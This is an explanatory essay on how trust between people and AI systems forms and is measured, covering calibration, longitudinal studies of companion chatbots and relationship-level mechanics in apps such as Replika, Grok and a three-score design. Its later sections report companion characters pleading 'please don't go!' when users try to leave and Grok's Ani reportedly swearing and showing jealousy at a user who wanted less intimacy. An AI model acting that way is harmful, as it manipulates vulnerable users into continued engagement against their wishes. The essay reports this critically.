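# How trust between people and AI systems develops, and whether it should match reliability

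## What is trust in an AI system, and how is it measured?

Researchers in psychology, engineering and human–computer interaction study trust in AI to learn why people act on a machine's output, hand it tasks or tell it private things, and whether they do so more or less than they should. The work is older than chatbots and grew largely out of problems with industrial automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, describes some of the cases. Pilots left the autopilot in control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers that would have helped them. Chatbots have widened the subject, because people now confide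 in machines as well as operate them. Some companion apps (chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support) store a score for the relationship and change their behaviour as the score rises.

Whether someone trusts an AI system depends on what they are trusting it to do. Suppose a woman uses the same chatbot to check how much of a painkiller she can take with her other medicine, to find the deadline for appealing against an eviction notice, and to seek comfort a month after her mother's death. She may trust it on the dose because its earlier answers matched the leaflet in the box, but doubt it on the deadline because she would learn of a mistake only after the date had passed. When she seeks comfort, correctness hardly matters, and what she puts at risk is whatever she types. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) insists that the question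 "Do you trust them?" needs a second question, "trust them to do what?" The paper is about managers and employees, but the point applies equally to chatbots.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and dependence

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The two definitions describe adjacent steps in a sequence that Lee and See take from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Combining them gives a workable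 definition of trust as an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to serve one's interests.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but either can occur alone. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The woman with the eviction notice may doubt the chatbot's date but use it anyway because she cannot afford a lawyer. According to Mayer and colleagues, people act on their trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on two tasks may therefore follow it on the one she sees as less risky and ignore it on the other. An observer who saw only her behaviour would wrongly conclude that her trust had changed.

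Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system that would justify trust, whether or not anyone has noticed them. It is debatable whether the word "trust" applies to software at all. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. A chatbot falls somewhere between an employee, who acts with volition, and the weather, which does not. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people in any case attribute motives to machines that talk.

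Emotional dependence is also distinct from trust. A person depends emotionally on a chatbot when she needs it for comfort or stability so much that its absence distresses her. She doesn't have to think highly of it. She may consider its advice poor and still find the evening unbearable when the service is down.

### The grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues reviewed many lists of what makes people trust one another and reduced them to three factors: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills to get results in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. To show that these factors are separate, they give the example of a manager who might mentor an employee. Even if the manager is clearly competent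 and honest, the employee might not admit her mistakes if the manager has no attachment to her. The manager could honourably use the information for the good of the company. A kind mentor who does not know how the firm works could damage her career just as much.

Lee and See adapt these grounds to machines. Performance, the counterpart of ability, is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process, the counterpart of integrity, is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose, which stands in for benevolence, is why its designers built it. For the eviction deadline, performance would be the chatbot's record on such dates, and process would be whether it looks up the court's current rules or generates a date from its training data. Purpose is harder to apply because the definition of benevolence excludes the profit motive. If a chatbot's goodwill is really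 its maker's, a company that earns money from long conversations fits that definition poorly. A user can correctly judge that the replies are warm and still be wrong about what the product is for.

Trust can also be divided in a way that cuts across these grounds. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995), a study of 194 managers and professionals, separates cognition-based trust, which comes from evidence that a colleague is reliable, from affect-based trust, which comes from an emotional bond and a belief that the care is mutual. McAllister thought that people usually need some cognition-based trust before affect-based trust can form. Once formed, affect-based trust can outlast the evidence, because people come to take the other's good motives as settled and explain lapses away. If trust in chatbots works the same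 way, a warm system could keep its users' trust through a run of errors that would make them stop trusting a cold one.

Cognitive and affective trust may not separate cleanly. In a 2023 review and meta-analysis, Legood and colleagues advised researchers against using McAllister's definitions and scales because they do not adequately distinguish the two. For AI, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, built a new questionnaire from pairs of opposite adjectives. They had 151 people rate human and AI agents in short written scenarios, such as a diagnosis or a ride in a self-driving taxi. In the ratings, 18 pairs formed a group for cognitive trust and 9 formed one for affective trust, but the two groups correlated at 0.78, so they share about 60% of their variance. The researchers dropped six pairs that did not fit cleanly into either group, including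 "malicious–benevolent" and "insincere–sincere", which came closest to naming goodwill and honesty.

The distinction is still worth keeping because trust based on judgement and trust based on feeling seem to affect different decisions. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (2024), a study of trust between people at work, found that strong judgement-based trust could mostly substitute for feeling when people decided whether to rely on a colleague, but not when they decided whether to disclose something. This result may not transfer to software. If it does, a system's impressive record on drug doses will not be enough to make the woman talk to it about her mother.

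The standard account of how such talk develops is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. They describe self-disclosure, or telling others personal things, by its breadth (how many topics a person opens up about) and its depth (how intimate the details are). Strangers exchange a few safe facts. As each person finds that the rewards of talking (sympathy, interest, relief) outweigh the drawbacks (embarrassment, the chance of betrayal), and expects that to continue, they discuss more topics and go further into each. Breadth usually increases faster than depth. If the drawbacks come to outweigh the rewards, people can withdraw.

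### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how reliable the system is at the task in question. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95% of dose questions and 70% of legal deadlines, and the woman expects it to be right 90% of the time on both. She undertrusts it on doses by 5 percentage points and overtrusts it on deadlines by 20. If she followed it on 100 deadlines, she would expect 10 wrong dates and get 30. The example simplifies trust by treating it as a forecast of accuracy, but some such conversion is needed to compare an attitude with an error rate.

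Even if her trust is calibrated, she still has to decide whether to rely on the chatbot. Appropriate reliance means following the system when that improves the outcome and not otherwise, so it depends on her alternatives. If she could get the date right 85 times in 100 by reading the court's own website, she should not use a chatbot that is right 70 times in 100, however accurately she rates it. She should use that same chatbot if her only alternative is a guess. Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are easy to confuse, and Benk and Sokol (2026) note in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with an AI's predictions. Both also require somebody to know the right answer, and nobody knows it on Friday night.

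Trust can be calibrated on average but wrong about individual tasks. In the example, the chatbot's accuracy averages 82.5% across equal numbers of the two tasks. Someone who expected 82.5% on each would have no error on average but would be wrong about both tasks, by 12.5 points in opposite directions. This person's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

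Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of a system and to its capabilities at a given time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts or doubts individual functions rather than the system as a whole. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as capabilities change from moment to moment. A user who trusts a whole app because it is good at recipes has low functional specificity. If the company replaces the underlying model overnight and her trust stays the same, it also lacks temporal specificity. Both kinds seem especially hard to achieve with general-purpose chatbots, since they use the same text box and fluent tone for every function.

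### Four ways of measuring it

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness and risk-taking as an act, so they conclude that researchers need to measure trust with surveys or similar methods and risk-taking by observation. They count checking up on someone as evidence that the person checking has not taken the risk. Most measures of trust in AI either ask people about their trust or observe their behavior.

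| Measure | What the researcher records | What can move it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with statements about the system | Mood, wording, how general the statements are |
| Advice-taking | How far a person shifts an answer towards the AI's | Confidence in one's own answer, the stakes |
| Delegation | Whether a person hands over a task, and how often they check on it | Workload, effort, a sense of who is responsible |
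| Disclosure | How many topics a person opens up about, and how intimately | Need, loneliness, beliefs about privacy |

Advice-taking has a convenient formula. The participant gives an answer, sees the AI's, and gives a final one. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moved divided by the distance to the AI's answer:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

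If the woman thinks she has 14 days to appeal, the chatbot gives 30, and she settles on 26, she has moved 12 of the 16 days toward its answer, so the weight is 12/16, or 0.75. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it fully. The weight measures reliance, and someone who knows nothing about the law may score 0.75 while trusting the chatbot very little.

Delegation has the same weakness, because the same decision to delegate can reflect different mixtures of motives. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a human operator, although the same controller did the work in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants thought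 they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared also mattered.

Questionnaire answers and behaviour sometimes conflict. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were then more likely to neglect the automated aids. They also cite Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured people's general complacency about automation with a questionnaire. In one condition, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures and those with low scores caught 18.7%, so using the questionnaire to identify careless operators would have picked out the wrong people.

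Even two self-report measures of trust can give different results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 verdicts from an AI that classifies skin lesions. Participants rated each verdict on sliders and also filled in a 30-item questionnaire on the system as a whole. The AI did better on some sets of cases than on others. Which set a participant saw explained 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case trust ratings but only 0.2% of the variation in the questionnaire, which suggests that a general questionnaire is poor at detecting what people have just experienced. On the sliders, participants rated their trust in each verdict, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy separately, but the three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so the answers barely reflected the distinctions that researchers draw between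 them.

The wording of a trust questionnaire can also lead it to measure dependence. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023), one questionnaire item for affective trust is whether participants would feel "a sense of loss" if they lost access to the agent. The same item could be used equally well to test for emotional dependence. Mood also affected the ratings, which averaged 1.29 among angry participants and 2.47 among happy ones.

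### What counts as a high score

Until recently, most people who used trust questionnaires could only compare one group's scores with another's. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) proposed a guideline for interpreting scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale. The scale has nine statements about a system's competence, its benevolence, the risk of using it, and the legal and technical safeguards around it. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the risk items by subtracting each rating from 6, then averages all nine items to get the trust score. The guideline treats a score of 2.30 or below as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or above as overtrust.

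The ranges come from two studies that pooled a series of online surveys. In one, 711 people watched video excerpts about police facial recognition in China and London. In the other, 227 people watched a news segment about paying by face. After the nine statements, everyone also chose one of seven phrases, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". In the smaller study, the average scores for some neighbouring phrases did not differ reliably, so the researchers merged the seven phrases into four groups and set the boundaries using the confidence intervals around the group means. The groups were very similar in the two studies. People in the "completely" group, for example, averaged 3.68 in one and 3.67 in the other.

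That agreement is some evidence that the scale is consistent, but it does not show that 3.61 is too much trust. Neither study measured how accurate the systems were, and participants judged them from videos under four minutes long. Beltrão and colleagues decided in advance, on theoretical grounds, that complete trust signals overtrust and that moderate-to-high trust is usually right. (They cite Lee and See for this, but use "resolution" for the match between trust and capability, which Lee and See call calibration.) Their ranges would therefore flag a score of 4 as overtrust even if the system were excellent, and accept a score of 3 even if it were bad. The upper boundary also fits the data loosely. Assuming a roughly normal spread, the group size and standard error in the larger study suggest that about two in five people in the "completely" group would have scored 3.60 or less and counted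 as adequate. Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges are not normative and that two similar technologies are a narrow basis for them.

The single score also combines the different grounds of trust the scale measures. A respondent who finds a chatbot middling in every respect can average 3.22, and so can one who gives it full marks for competence, thinks well of the safeguards, considers it risky and doubts that it will act in her interest. Beltrão and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the separate averages. The competence statements have a blank for the system's function, so the woman could fill in the scale once for doses and once for deadlines, and would probably get two different scores. Someone would have to check the chatbot's answers to find out whether either score was too high.

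## How does trust in a chatbot change over weeks and months?

To measure how trust in a chatbot changes, researchers have to follow the same people over time, and few have done so. Their results are less orderly than the gradual deepening that social penetration theory describes. People often feel closer to a chatbot and tell it more after repeated use, but some confide almost at once, some come to feel less close, and ratings can dip before they recover. Most of these studies measure closeness, attachment or disclosure, which are only indirect evidence of trust.

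### New users of Replika

Much of the early evidence comes from Replika, a companion app in which each user builds a relationship with one chatbot. *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (Skjuve, 2025) brings together three studies of Replika users, all conducted before ChatGPT was released. In the first, 18 people in long relationships with their Replika recalled how those relationships had formed. The other two followed new users over 12 weeks. Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 people during that time and had 28 fill in a questionnaire about self-disclosure every two weeks. The two groups overlap.

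Social penetration theory fitted people's relationships with Replika fairly well. Most relationships formed gradually, and people grew closer to Replika as they told it more. As the theory predicts, they also weighed rewards, such as company and a chance to reflect on themselves, against drawbacks, which were mostly technical.

The timing of disclosure fitted the theory less well. Some users confided early instead of starting with safe facts, perhaps because a chatbot cannot gossip or recoil as a stranger might. The range of topics sometimes shrank as the relationship matured, whereas under the theory it should widen. Depth developed in at least four ways, and some users found talk about their day, or a game of make-believe, as intimate as talk about their feelings, so researchers cannot judge depth from the topic alone. The theory also requires both sides to reveal themselves, which Replika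 cannot do in the ordinary sense. Skjuve suggests dropping that requirement and treating trust in a chatbot as partly practical and partly emotional, much as McAllister did for trust between colleagues.

Unpredictable events could also stall or end a relationship. The theory can count a technical fault as a drawback, but it was built for friendships, where drawbacks usually come from the other person's behavior. A bug might end a Replika user's relationship with the chatbot even if the user has done everything that normally deepens a friendship.

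People may never warm to a companion chatbot they did not choose to use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) infer from the Replika interviews that a relationship needs about a week of regular use to form. But they also describe an earlier experiment in which Croes and Antheunis assigned people to talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and both disclosure and attraction fell. The difference could be because Mitsuku ran on hand-written rules or because its users had not sought it out.

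### A new chatbot compared with people's own companions

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tried to observe a relationship from its first conversation. They surveyed 303 American adults about the companions they already had on Replika or Character.ai, a service on which people talk to chatbot characters. They then invited those with a verified chat history to talk to a new bot once a week for four weeks. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had hardly any personality. The researchers instructed it to act as an AI companion, listen, and keep its replies under 150 words. After each session, participants rated it on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companions. None of these is a trust scale, but several measure closely related things, such as attachment, perceived safety and willingness to disclose. The first week had 110 participants and the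 fourth had 84.

Hwang and colleagues report that perceptions of Study Bot converged on perceptions of people's own companions from week 3. The table gives the gap between the two for five of the measures, in points on the rating scale. A positive number means Study Bot scored lower.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (seeming able to think, plan and act) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
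| Parasocial interaction (feeling as if with a friend) | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

For the first four measures, "converged" mostly means that ratings recovered from a dip. The gap in engagement was the same in week 4 as in week 1. At the end, ratings on nine of the 22 measures still differed reliably from those for people's own companions. Hwang and colleagues estimate that the ratings would match after two to four more sessions, but they get this by extending a U-shaped curve, which has to keep rising once it has turned. The same equations therefore predict that a bot with almost no personality would soon overtake the companions people had chosen.

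Study Bot seems to have done so well in its first week because people brought expectations from their own companions. On every measure, their ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot, so early trust in a new chatbot may mostly reflect experience with a previous one. The dip is harder to explain. The novelty may have worn off, but the second session was also the first in which the bot could draw on earlier conversations, and some participants may have disliked that.

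The gap in depth of disclosure, by contrast, was large at the start and had nearly halved by week 4, so this measure looks most like the slow deepening the theory describes.

Other results from the same project fit the theory less well. Hwang and colleagues tested a sequence in which a user's picture of the chatbot leads to a sense of relationship with it, then to engagement and disclosure, and then to attachment and dependence. Using several measures for each step, they tested 840 versions of the sequence in the survey of 303 users. Nearly all held, and the ones that failed all included disclosure sentiment, which is whether the things a person reveals are mostly positive or mostly negative. Research on human relationships emphasises that people grow closer by sharing more than the pleasant things, but among companion users the balance made no detectable difference. Engagement still predicted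 attachment and dependence when the researchers held the disclosure measures constant. This suggests that a user could become attached by engaging with the chatbot without ever mentioning a hardship.

The damage to the theory is limited, though, because its main concepts are breadth and depth, not sentiment, and the sequences that ran through the amount and depth of disclosure held when the researchers tested them one at a time. The comparison may also have unfairly favored engagement, because Hwang and colleagues define it to include mutual disclosure. The 303 users answered everything in one sitting, so the study cannot establish what came first. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps, so that engagement and disclosure came before the sense of relationship, about half of the sequences still held.

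A larger experiment offers better evidence that repetition itself matters, although it lasted only five days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three versions of a chatbot and had them talk to it about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered previous sessions, one had a profile of the user from an earlier survey, and one started afresh every day. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last, in the group whose chatbot remembered nothing, and it rose no faster in the other two. Over the five days, participants in all three groups also came to describe their conversations as more intimate and said they were more likely to act on the advice. Their agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with an AI rose by 0.74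 points on average.

Participants also rated the chatbot as more competent each day, though they did not rate its replies as any more appropriate. They had little to check its advice against, since advice about a strained friendship rarely proves right or wrong by the next day. Where people can see mistakes, they often rely on a system heavily at first and cut back only as errors appear. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, and the topic changed each day, so some of the rise could come from the topics or from practice with the same questions. Still, the results from Akbulut and colleagues make it hard to argue that people will warm to a chatbot only after it has information about them.

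### My AI on Snapchat

Outside an experiment, a chatbot comes with a brand, adverts and a privacy policy. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 young adults from Sweden and Norway who used My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, however they liked for four weeks in 2024. They answered open-ended questions about trust after one week, at the midpoint and at the end, and 25 completed all three rounds.

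Most users found My AI competent enough for everyday purposes (one credited it with "a banger carbonara") but would not rely on it for facts, since it gave no sources. How much its errors damaged their trust depended on what they expected. Those who treated it as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were disappointed, while those who treated it as company forgave it more.

My AI's friendly, human manner made it easy to talk to, and several people were instinctively polite to it. But some trusted it less because they found its warmth false, and one called it "a system to stroke one's ego".

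Nearly all participants worried about privacy. They did not know what Snapchat stored or how it might use their conversations, so many limited what they typed. In Lee and See's terms, they could be satisfied with the chatbot's performance but suspicious of its purpose. One participant judged its purpose by its advertising, saying "It keeps sending me adverts."

Over the month, participants' views of My AI changed in different ways. Some came to find it natural to use and found new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed errors, commercial content or how little they knew about their data. No one described a strong bond, and several said they would stop using it because they doubted they could trust it. An average trust score could have stayed level despite these individual changes.

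Landerberg and colleagues asked directly about ability, human-likeness, transparency and privacy, so users naturally talked about them a lot. The changes in individual users' trust are more informative, because the questions did not imply that trust should go up or down.

### The companion and the company

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* They report that people using companion apps, unlike Snapchat's users, sometimes lose sight of the company behind the chatbot. They spoke to each person only once, in early 2025, so any evidence of change over time comes from participants' memories. Several remembered opening up gradually. One began with "basic things" and shared more as the chatbot came to seem more human. The chatbot's memory of past conversations helped, because people felt that it knew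 them.

Participants also felt safer confiding in the companion than in a friend, who might judge them or pass a secret on. This privacy with the companion is separate from privacy with the company, which receives whatever the user confides. Feeling safe with the companion occasionally distracted some participants from the company as they confided. One said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake".

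Many participants stayed wary of the company even though they trusted the companion. They held back full names, photographs or government ID numbers, and some used a false name or a separate email address. Others trusted the company too, or had decided that worrying was pointless. These precautions mostly hide users' identities, but the company still receives whatever they say about their health, family or sex life.

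A long relationship can change what users fear. Several people Chiu and Foote interviewed worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too many, because losing them would mean starting again with a companion that did not know them. A user with that worry has a reason to want the company to keep everything.

### Who stays to the end

All of this evidence has gaps, and some of them bias it towards showing growing trust. Pi and Hunter (2026), in *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, reviewed 17 studies and found that none defined "longitudinal", although most described themselves that way. Few tracked how behaviour or wellbeing changed during the study; most compared the beginning with the end, which can hide changes in between. If Hwang and colleagues had collected ratings only in weeks 1 and 4, they would have found no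 change in the engagement gap and missed the dip.

Drop-out is probably the most serious problem. Suppose ten people rate their trust in a chatbot, five giving it 2 out of 5 and five giving it 4. The average is 3. If three of the people who gave it 2 leave, the average rises to about 3.4, though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may have happened with Study Bot, because Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that less engaged participants were more likely to leave. Their absence could explain part of the recovery in weeks 3 and 4.

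Drop-out can also distort comparisons between chatbots. In a six-week study of chatbots that coached people to exercise, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), 18 participants did not finish. Nine of them had the version without empathy, six had the standard version, and three had the empathetic one. Participants also trusted the empathetic version more. If the people who left were those who trusted their chatbot least, the real difference in trust was larger than the weekly ratings show.

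Longer studies lose more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tried to survey 1,182 users of Character.AI again after about a year, and 439 (37%) responded. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept them in the main analysis with their use set to zero, and applied a statistical correction for the people who never replied. Both steps are sensible, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out, and the 743 who did not respond could have left out of boredom, distrust or dislike of surveys. Akbulut and colleagues lost under 10% of those who started, at similar rates in each group, but they followed people for only five days.

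Self-selection works in the same direction. The Replika studies, Study Bot and the interviews about privacy all recruited people who had already chosen a companion app, and Study Bot's participants already had chat histories. Landerberg and colleagues instead recruited Snapchat users with little experience of My AI through their own contacts, and found no strong bonds. My AI is a different product, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat Replika's users as typical. The samples are also small. Interviews with 25 people can show that some users confide early, but not what share of new users do.

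Product updates can complicate studies of trust in chatbots, a problem that studies of human friendship do not have. In early 2023 Replika removed erotic role play, and some users felt that their companion had become someone else and mourned it. If that had happened in the sixth week of a 12-week study, a questionnaire would have recorded a fall in trust but not the cause. Interviews would probably have revealed the cause, because participants would have talked mostly about the change. Researchers can avoid the problem by building their own chatbot, as Hwang and colleagues did, but then they are studying a bot that participants did not choose and that disappears after a month.

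## How do companion systems unlock behaviour as a relationship develops?

A companion app has a record of every session, while researchers struggle to follow the same users for months. Some companies turn that record into a score for the relationship. The simplest design keeps one number, usually shown as a level, which rises with use and unlocks features. A more elaborate design scores trust, engagement and depth of disclosure separately, and lets the chatbot become more personal only when certain scores are high enough. The effects of either design depend heavily on what raises the scores and what they unlock.

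### Levels in Replika, Linky and Paradot

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five widely used companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. One researcher followed a script for each app, which involved signing up, creating a character, trying the free features, and then buying a subscription, using what it unlocked and cancelling it. The script also included leaving each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. After the sign-up stage, two annotators independently reviewed the recordings of each app and noted anything that might manipulate a user.

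Replika, Linky and Paradot each assigned a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raised the level, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Paradot awarded "relationship points", and at least once the level jumped without explanation. All three apps also gave users a daily reward, in the app's own currency, for opening them.

One researcher making a scripted visit can establish that levels exist and how the early ones work, but cannot reach the later ones, as Rauh and colleagues acknowledge. Such a visit also doesn't measure how the levels affect users.

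According to Replika's help page *What is XP and how does it work?*, users earn experience points (XP) by chatting, with no daily limit. Between levels 10 and 30, the chatbot may try out many topics to find what interests the user. By level 30 it should know the user noticeably better, and by about level 50 it is usually "quite well established and personalized". According to another Replika help page, users earn coins at each new level, with a bonus every ten levels, and subscribers also get gems. Users can spend coins and gems on clothes, furniture or changes to the chatbot's personality. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, describes quests, such as reading the chatbot's diary, that also earn rewards.

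These pages mix two kinds of change. The chatbot learns about the user from stored conversations and feedback, and would presumably learn just as quickly if the app displayed no level. To that extent, the level only records use. The coins, however, exist only to reward users for reaching the next level. A user who wants a new personality trait for her companion can either earn it by talking or pay for it.

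XP also doesn't depend on what the conversation is like. The woman whose mother has died would earn it whether she spent the evening talking about her grief or about television. The designers chose this, since a single score can reflect the kind of conversation. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a simulated patient whose one score reaches the middle level of disclosure after 6 to 8 turns of skilled listening, or about 150 neutral ones.

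Rauh and colleagues disagreed about whether locking features behind levels is a dark pattern, which they define as an interface that steers choices or information to benefit its designer at the user's expense. They differed over degree. A hat unlocked after ten evenings of conversation is not so different from a free coffee on a loyalty card. Locked intimacy is harder to defend, since a user who has become attached may badly want it and can get it only by using the app more. Rauh and colleagues think the levels ultimately exist to make money. This is a reasonable inference from the shops and subscriptions around the levels, but it is based on the interface alone.

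In all five apps, characters sent messages expressing vulnerability and longing from the beginning, whatever the level. Nomi had no levels and no shop, yet when the researcher announced that they were deleting the app, its reply included "please don't go!" Banning levels would therefore leave much of the pressure on users in place. Social penetration theory describes closeness as developing gradually, but in these apps the character professes closeness at once, while accessories take time to unlock.

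### Streaks and levels in Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has animated companions with relationship levels. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and both free and paid plans. Talking to a companion or doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level. Keeping up a streak of unbroken use unlocked clothing for the companion. Full access to the companions required a subscription.

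*Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (Conger, New York Times, 2025) describes levels of conversation that unlocked more sexually explicit content with Ani, one of xAI's adult characters. According to online guides, users earned points for long conversations, for sharing their hopes and dreams, and for remembering earlier conversations. The guides are not xAI's own documentation, and the company did not answer Conger's questions.

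If the guides are right, Grok gave people points for confiding. Social penetration theory describes different rewards, such as sympathy or relief. Someone might tell Ani his hopes because he trusts her, or because he needs a few more points for the next outfit, and the transcript would look the same. That makes disclosure a weaker measure of trust, both for researchers and for the company.

At least one user found it harder to reduce the intimacy than to increase it. Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day, told the chatbot he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. He said it swore at him and expressed jealousy, and he eventually deleted his chat history. This is only one account, but it points to a gap in the design, because a level that only rises has no setting for a person who wants to keep the companion with less intimacy.

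Common Sense Media concludes that the levels and streaks create dependency. Its testers posed as teenagers and did not follow real ones, so they documented features that encourage frequent use but did not measure how those features affect teenagers.

### A system with three scores

*Relationship Management System* (Sedoshkin, 2025) gives the most detailed published design. Sedoshkin works at Wehead and declares no competing interests. However, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Has Been Given a Face And It's Super Weird* (2024) identifies him as the founder of Zero Distance, which sells the Wehead, a $4,950 device that gives ChatGPT a face on a set of screens. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how to keep people talking to the device.

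The system places each user in one of ten stages, which Sedoshkin takes from the communication scholar Mark Knapp's model of human relationships. The relationship develops in stages 1 to 5 and deteriorates in stages 6 to 10. The stage determines the chatbot's persona, what it should and shouldn't do, and how personal it may get. Within a stage, the chatbot also works towards a goal lasting 7 to 10 days, with daily instructions that include suggested questions and topics to avoid. The software puts all of this in the language model's prompt, along with facts it has stored about the user, such as recent mood.

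After each session a component called the Trust Evaluator gives three scores:

- trust, from 0 to 10
- engagement, from 0 to 10
- depth of disclosure, from 1 to 10

It estimates them from the session log, using signs such as the user's politeness, gratitude, message length and reply speed, how personal the topics are, and how often she comes back.

One unusually good or bad evening could distort these scores, so the system smooths them. The new smoothed score is 30% of the latest session's score and 70% of the previous smoothed score. For trust, written as τ with a hat for the smoothed version, that is:

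$$\hat{\tau}_t = 0.3\,\tau_t + 0.7\,\hat{\tau}_{t-1}$$

The software then checks whether the user can move forward. Sedoshkin gives three rules as examples.

| Move | Smoothed trust | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 to 2 | at least 3.0 | at least 3 sessions |
| Stage 2 to 3 | at least 4.5 | at least 8 sessions |
| Stage 3 to 4 | at least 6.5 | disclosure depth of at least 7 |

Suppose a user in stage 2 has a smoothed trust score of 4.2 and her next session scores 7. Her new smoothed score is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4.2 = 5.04, which is above the threshold of 4.5. She enters stage 3 only if she has also had at least eight sessions. If this was her sixth, she stays in stage 2 for at least two more, however well they go. If the session had scored 5, her smoothed score would have been 4.44, so she would have missed the threshold too.

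Four more sessions scoring 7 would raise her trust from 5.04 to 6.53, enough for stage 4. The smoothing therefore delays her by days or perhaps a couple of weeks, depending on how often she talks, far less than the months a human friendship might take.

If the mistakes in one session are unrelated to those in the next, smoothing with this formula cuts their typical size to about 42% of what it was, but it doesn't correct mistakes that recur in every session. Someone brought up to be polite to everybody will look trusting each time, so their average score will still be wrong. Sedoshkin recognises that signs like politeness vary between cultures and reports that the system also misread sarcasm.

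### Requiring every score to pass

The rule for stage 4 requires both trust and depth to reach their thresholds. A designer could instead average the two scores and compare the result with the average of the thresholds, which is 6.75. The two conditions look similar:

$$\hat{\tau} \ge 6.5 \;\text{ and }\; d \ge 7 \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \frac{\hat{\tau} + d}{2} \ge 6.75$$

A cheerful user might talk to her companion constantly about recipes and television but never about herself, and score 9.5 for trust and 4 for depth. Her average of 6.75 would be just enough for a system that averaged the scores to promote her, because three extra points of trust would make up for three missing points of depth. Sedoshkin's rule keeps her in stage 3. This seems right for a companion, because she has given no sign that she wants to discuss anything personal.

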